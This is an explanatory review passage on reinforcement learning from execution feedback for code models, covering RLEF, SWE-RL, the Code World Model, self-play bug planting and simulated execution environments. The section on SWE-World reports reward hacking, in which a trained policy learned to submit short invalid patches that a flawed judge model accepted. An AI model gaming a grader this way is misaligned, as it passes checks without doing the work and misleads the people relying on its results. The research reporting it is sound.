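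Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, working outside Meta, objected to the reinforcement learning itself in *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (2025). They argue that writing code over several turns is "one-step recoverable", meaning that a correct program is always available as the next response, however bad the earlier attempts, and that whether it is correct depends only on the problem. An ideal programmer would therefore not need to plan over several turns, and training would not need to pass credit back from a late success to an early failure.

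µCODE trains a second model to score programs, then fine-tunes the first model to write the highest-scoring program found for each problem from any point in the conversation. A model could in principle write a correct program from any point, but it doesn't follow that it can find one equally easily from every point. An 8B model is far from an ideal programmer, and a failed attempt with its error message can make the next attempt easier, which is why random feedback hurt the RLEF models.

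Starting from Llama 3.1 8B and allowing up to three turns, µCODE raised the MBPP score from 58.9 to 62.3 but lowered the HumanEval score from 60.4 to 57.9. Jain and colleagues trained on only 374 short problems and compared µCODE with other forms of imitation, not with RLEF. They show that simpler training can sometimes work on easy problems, but this doesn't undermine RLEF's results on hard ones.

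### Newer models and the closest replication

RLEF's premise that models gain little from feedback without special training has held up less well than its results. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) prompted seven newer models to repair their programs, with up to five attempts each. On HumanEval, Llama 3.1 8B still did better with five independent samples (79.9%) than with repair (76.8%). Llama 3.3 70B did better with repair (93.3%, against 90.9%) and used less than half the tokens. Repair was also better for Llama 4 Scout and tied with independent sampling for Qwen3 32B.

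The differences amount to a handful of problems, and the two methods used different temperatures. The same tests supplied the feedback and determined the score, which favours repair. Still, the larger models now seem to repair code competently on easy problems when simply prompted to.

Repair by prompting also makes some results worse. In *FindStatBench* (2026), a benchmark of programs for combinatorics, one round of feedback raised the score of Qwen3-235B, a large open model, from 37.8% to 42.7%, improving the result on 385 tasks but worsening it on 274.

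In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) ran the kind of control that RLEF's random-feedback test lacked, using three untrained models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The models got four more attempts, under different conditions, at 290 cases in which eight attempts had all failed the public tests. They solved 26 cases when shown their failed program and the real test results, 11 when generic advice replaced the results, and 8 when shown only the failed program. But they also solved 26 when they started afresh, without the failed program or any feedback.

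For these models, the test results only made up for the harm of seeing the old program. Even that benefit is tentative, because in a small second sample generic advice worked better than real results. The finding agrees with RLEF's account of small untrained models, and it shows how much training has to improve repair before it works better than starting from scratch.

The closest work to a replication also comes from FAIR, but without Synnaeve. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) trained the Code World Model on CodeContests with real execution feedback and one repair per problem. It solved 65.3% of problems on the combined validation and test sets, compared with 60.8% after single-turn reinforcement learning. On 287 problems from LiveCodeBench, a newer collection, the scores were 63.8% and 61.0%. Multi-turn training therefore still has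 an advantage in a much stronger model, though the advantage is smaller.

This is weaker support than it first appears, because the model with feedback could write up to ten programs per problem and the single-turn model could write only one. The model with feedback had also trained on predicting what programs print, unlike the single-turn model.

Maimon and colleagues mainly wanted to replace real execution with the model's own prediction of the output. With predicted feedback, the trained model turned 10.4% of its attempts from wrong to right and 5.0% from right to wrong, which raised its score from 57.8% to 63.2%. Its first programs were three points worse than the single-turn model's, as one would expect from the warning in *MusaCoder*. Without the training, the same procedure lowered the Code World Model's score by 4.8 points, because the model predicted outputs badly and ignored the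 feedback.

The trained model did better when it wrote ten separate programs and used its own predictions to choose among them than when it had up to ten turns of repair, although it used only 3.3 of those turns on average. Maimon and colleagues suspect that the model keeps fixing one program when it should be trying another.

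## From repairing one program to working in whole repositories, 2025 to 2026

Each problem in RLEF can be solved with one short program. Most programming work starts instead from a repository, the collection of files that makes up a project, and often from an issue, a written report of something wrong with it. Running a repository's tests requires first installing everything the project depends on, which is slow and often fails. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) cited RLEF as an example of reinforcement learning that had been limited to competitive programming, where code is easy to run. Synnaeve is the seventh of its nine authors.

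### Rewarding resemblance to the real fix

SWE-RL avoids the problem by not running any code during training. The team collected about 11 million pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from GitHub and trained on selected ones that had fixed a reported bug. Llama 3.3 70B received the bug report and the full text of the relevant files, reasoned about them and wrote an edit. An edit in the wrong format scored −1. Any other edit scored from 0 to 1, depending on how similar it was to the developer's own patch (the lines the developer had changed).

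The similarity score is twice the number of matching characters divided by the total length of the two texts. Suppose the developer's fix was the line `if count > 0:`. The line `if count < 0:` is wrong but scores 0.92, while `if count:` scores only 0.82, even though it does the same job as the real fix as long as the count is never negative. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may keep the model from exploring fixes that work but look different. However, the reward does give partial credit. When they rewarded only exact matches, the average reward was still near zero at the end of training.

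The trained model resolved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues, scored by whether the repository's tests pass after the model's change. The model wrote 500 patches per issue and the team ran tests to choose one, so the method avoided executing code only during training. With 20 patches per issue, the score was 33.6%. The effect of training is clearer in a simpler test, where the model was given the right files and had one try at each issue. It fixed 34.8% of the issues, compared with 29.6% for a version trained with supervised fine-tuning and 5.4% for the original Llama, which got the edit format right only 12% of the time.

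### Learning what code does

When RLEF appeared in October 2024, Synnaeve wrote on X that it "will lead to world models", according to an unofficial copy of his profile. A world model is a learned model of how an environment responds to actions. A year later, his group released one for code, the 32-billion-parameter Code World Model (CWM). The paper describing it, *CWM* (Copet, Carbonneaux and colleagues, 2025), lists Synnaeve as one of three senior core contributors.

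The team argue that a model can't master coding by learning only what code looks like. A programmer also knows how a line changes the variables, and can predict how a change to a codebase will affect its output. RLEF taught its models about execution at the end of training. CWM learns about it earlier, in mid-training, which comes between general pre-training and fine-tuning and uses a more specialised mix of data. The model was pre-trained on 8 trillion tokens of general text and code, then mid-trained on 5 trillion tokens, 30% of which were data chosen for world modelling.

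Much of this data consists of execution traces, line-by-line records of a program's variables as it runs. In one example, a function sets y to a, then adds y × i to y for each i from 0 to b − 1. With a = 1 and b = 3, y is 1 after the first pass, 2 after the second and 6 after the third. Given the code, the model learns to predict each line that runs and the values of the variables after it. The team traced over 120 million Python functions, along with the tests of about 21,000 repository set-ups. They also reused RLEF's framework to generate correct and incorrect contest programs, and traced those.

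The other new data came from agents, which are models that repeatedly issue commands and read the results. Copet and colleagues had Llama 3 70B and Qwen3-235B attempt tasks in 3,150 repositories and recorded 3 million attempts. In 45% of the attempts, a script had planted the bug, for example by swapping two variables or deleting an import. The rest involved real issues. The team kept the failed attempts because they wanted CWM to learn how a computer responds to both good and bad commands. For the same reason, they trained CWM to predict the computer's output as well as the agent's next command.

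### Agents that choose their own feedback

CWM's reinforcement learning covered software issues, contest problems and mathematics. For a software issue, the model has up to 128 turns, a shell in which it can run any command, and tools for editing files, creating files and submitting its work. The model chooses whether to reproduce the bug, write a test or search the code, and receives whatever its commands print, whereas in RLEF the training software chose what to run and reported the result in a fixed template.

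RLEF's loop of feedback and retries played a smaller role. The plain contest environment could return feedback and allow another attempt, but in the final joint run the team allowed only one attempt, with up to 64,000 tokens for reasoning. In a second contest environment, the model had tools and could write and run its own tests before answering.

For software issues, the reward is 1 if the patch passes the hidden tests. If it fails, the reward is 0 when the patch is more than 0.5 similar to the real fix, by SWE-RL's measure, and −1 otherwise. The 0 reward matters on hard issues. Suppose all eight attempts at an issue fail, but two are close enough to the real fix to get 0. If the attempts are equally long, the average reward is −0.75, so the two close attempts have an advantage of 0.75 and the others −0.25. If the only rewards were 1 and −1, all eight attempts would get −1 and the model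 would learn nothing from them.

| | RLEF | CWM |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | PPO | Variant of GRPO |
| Baseline | Learned value function | Average over eight attempts |
| KL penalty | 0.05 | None |
| Limits on a token's probability ratio | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.25 |
| Turns | Up to 3 | Up to 128 |
| H100 GPUs | 2,304 (70B model) | Up to 4,608 |

The higher upper limit lets promising but unlikely tokens gain more probability in each update, which helps keep the model's outputs varied. It partly replaces the KL penalty, which the team found they no longer needed. Standard GRPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, but the team left this step out. They also had to filter out gibberish, because a few attempts succeeded despite containing it and training reinforced it along with the fix.

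The first versions of the agent rarely resolved an issue without making a formatting error. So the team ran reinforcement learning, kept the best successful attempts, fine-tuned an earlier checkpoint on them and repeated the process. Over these rounds, the fine-tuned model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 30% to 37% and then to 43%. The final joint run added about 11 points, so much of CWM's score came from fine-tuning on its own successful attempts.

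### What traces and agent data each contributed

To see which data helped, Copet and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models with different mid-training mixes.

| World-modelling data | CRUXEval, outputs | CRUXEval, inputs | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 44.1 | 14.6 |
| Pull requests | 44.6 | 45.8 | 18.6 |
| Pull requests, traces | 73.9 | 51.5 | 18.4 |
| Pull requests, traces, agent attempts | 74.5 | 54.8 | 22.1 |

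The traces raised output prediction on CRUXEval by 29 points but barely changed the score on SWE-bench Verified, which fell by 0.2 points, or one issue. The agent attempts then raised the SWE-bench Verified score by 3.7 points, or about 18 issues. Evidently a model can get much better at predicting what a short function returns without getting better at fixing repositories, which raises doubts about the idea behind CWM.

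This does not disprove the idea, though. The team did not test training on the agent attempts without the traces, so the traces may have helped the model learn from them. These small models also had no reinforcement learning, and world modelling was meant to provide a better starting point for that stage.

The full-size CWM resolved 53.9% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified with one attempt at each. This rose to 65.8% when the team generated 16 patches per issue and chose one by running the existing tests and new ones the model wrote. Submitting the most common patch without running anything gave 58.4%, so more than half of the improvement seems to have come from execution.

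The score also depends on the harness, the software that supplies the prompts and tools. In the team's own harness, CWM's score fell to 42.1% when the model had only the shell. In Mini-SWE-Agent, a harness from outside Meta, its score was 37.6%. The model had evidently learned, in part, how to use one particular set of tools.

Meta compared CWM with three capable open-weight models on cybersecurity and on chemical and biological risks, and concluded that releasing it was unlikely to increase those risks meaningfully. In preliminary tests, CWM showed undesirable propensities about as often as most of the open models, though some, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, did so substantially less often.

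### Bugs that the model plants itself

On 30 September 2025, Synnaeve posted "Everything I know in RL in one tweet", according to the same unofficial copy of his profile. He favours frequent updates, high throughput, and exploration over exploitation. He finds it easy to learn from the successes of a different version of the policy, but hard to learn from its failures. Much of this matches CWM's training, in which the team fine-tuned on successful attempts by earlier versions and dropped attempts that were more than 100 updates old. He also advises "self-play or find asymmetric grounding", but doesn't explain the phrase.

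Self-play came next, in December 2025, when Wei, Sun and colleagues trained one model both to plant bugs and to repair them (*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*). Synnaeve is the sixth of the paper's nine authors. The model first explores a repository and works out how to run its tests. It then writes one patch that breaks the code and another that removes or weakens the tests that would catch the bug. After automatic checks that the bug is real, the same model has to repair the broken repository. The only task description it gets is the second patch in reverse, which shows the tests that the code should pass.

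The reward for a repair is 1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The reward for planting a bug is −1 if the bug is invalid, −0.8 if all or none of the repair attempts succeed, and otherwise 1 − 1.8s, where s is the share of attempts that succeed. For example, the reward is 0.775 if one in eight attempts succeeds and −0.575 if seven in eight do. Using this formula made almost no difference compared with simply rewarding valid bugs. The instructions for planting bugs mattered more. Without specific instructions, the model made trivial one-line changes, and it learned more when told to delete large pieces of code or undo past changes.

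Self-play training raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of 731 issues. The model also stayed ahead of one trained with the same settings on human-written issues and their tests. Both runs started from the fine-tuned CWM, which had already learned from successful attempts at human-reported issues. The result therefore shows only that the model can improve without new human-reported issues, which is a weaker claim than learning without human data. The comparison run may also have had less to gain, if its issues resembled those the model had already practised on.

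### Rewarding speed as well as correctness

RLEF gives a fast program the same reward as one that barely finishes within the time limit. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), with Synnaeve as last author, tried to train for speed too. Running time is hard to reward using the original CodeContests tests because they take less than a tenth of a second on average, so random variation in timing can decide which program looks faster.

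The team generated larger tests, ran them on separate machines and ranked each program against human solutions to the same problem. In the best setup for Qwen 2.5 7B, a program had to be correct and rank in the fastest 30%.

| Training of Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct and in the fastest half |
|---|---|
| Correctness only, original tests | 18.0 |
| Correctness only, new tests | 20.6 |
| Running time, original tests | 18.0 to 18.9 |
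| Running time, new tests | 21.2 to 21.7 |
| Rank against human solutions, new tests | 31.3 |

Better tests alone helped a little, but most of the gain came with the ranking. For CWM, the share of programs that were correct and in the fastest half rose from 30.7% to 50.4%. Neither model became less accurate overall. CWM's programs improved on the complexity class (how running time grows with input size) about half as often as the fastest human solutions did. The paper gives the rates as 13% for the model and 22% for humans, while the abstract on Meta's page for the paper gives 14% and 28%.

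As in work before RLEF, the model receives execution feedback only as a numerical reward. It writes a single program and never reads how long the program took to run. Chambon and colleagues deliberately chose this harder setting, in which the model has to pick a fast algorithm from the problem statement alone.

### Predicting execution instead of running it

Running all this code takes a lot of computing infrastructure, and two teams in 2026 studied how far predictions could replace running it. CWM predicts a program's execution line by line, but programmers usually use a debugger to jump to the part that interests them. In *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026), again with Synnaeve as last author, addressed this weakness by fine-tuning CWM to predict the variables after commands such as "go to this line" or "finish this function", and to work backwards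 from a result to possible inputs.

The neural debugger predicted the output of CRUXEval functions correctly 77.9% of the time when jumping straight to the end of the function, compared with 58.1% for the original CWM. Its accuracy rose to 83.2% when the prompt named the line that returns the result. CWM reaches 94.3%, however, if it can reason at length first. Most of the debugger's errors were in the values of variables, and it rarely got the next line wrong. Bugs often show up as wrong values, so these errors could matter a good deal in repair, which Beck and colleagues have not yet tested.

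*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026), from outside Synnaeve's group, went further and trained agents without running any of the repositories' code. The agent edits real files, but when it runs a program, one model predicts the output. When it submits a patch, a second model predicts the test report and whether the patch passes. Both models are given the real fix, which is hidden from the agent.

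Agents perform worse with predicted execution output than with real output. An agent based on the model MiniMax-M2.1 resolved 68.4% of SWE-bench Verified with real execution and 60.2% with the best predictions. For generating training data, the simulated environment worked about as well as the real one. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 52.2% after fine-tuning on 5,700 attempts from the simulated environment, compared with 51.4% after fine-tuning on the same number from the real environment. Sun and colleagues suggest that an agent can recover from small errors in the output it reads.

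Errors in the reward do more damage. When the second model judged patches without reasoning first, the policy soon learned to submit short, invalid patches that the second model wrongly accepted. With reasoning, training was stable and the agent reached 55.0%. It reached 68.2% when the second model chose among eight patches, but according to the team, that model sees the real fix and the benchmark's tests. The figure is therefore a poor comparison with CWM's 65.8%, and nobody could choose patches this way for an unsolved issue.

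### The wider shift to coding agents

By the end of 2025, reinforcement learning on software tasks had become common. Wei, Sun and colleagues list DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2, Qwen3-Coder, GLM-4.5 and Mistral's Devstral among the open models trained extensively on software engineering data and environments. They also describe DeepSWE, a 32-billion-parameter agent trained purely by reinforcement learning, using rewards from running the code.

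There is no good evidence that RLEF caused this. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues credit the January 2025 release of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with making reinforcement learning from rule-based rewards a crucial technique. RLEF's influence is easier to trace within FAIR, where CWM's developers reused its framework and its practice of generating new attempts while training continues. Outside Meta, the Amazon team behind MURPHY built on the same idea, and Sun and colleagues included the SWE-RL model in their comparisons.
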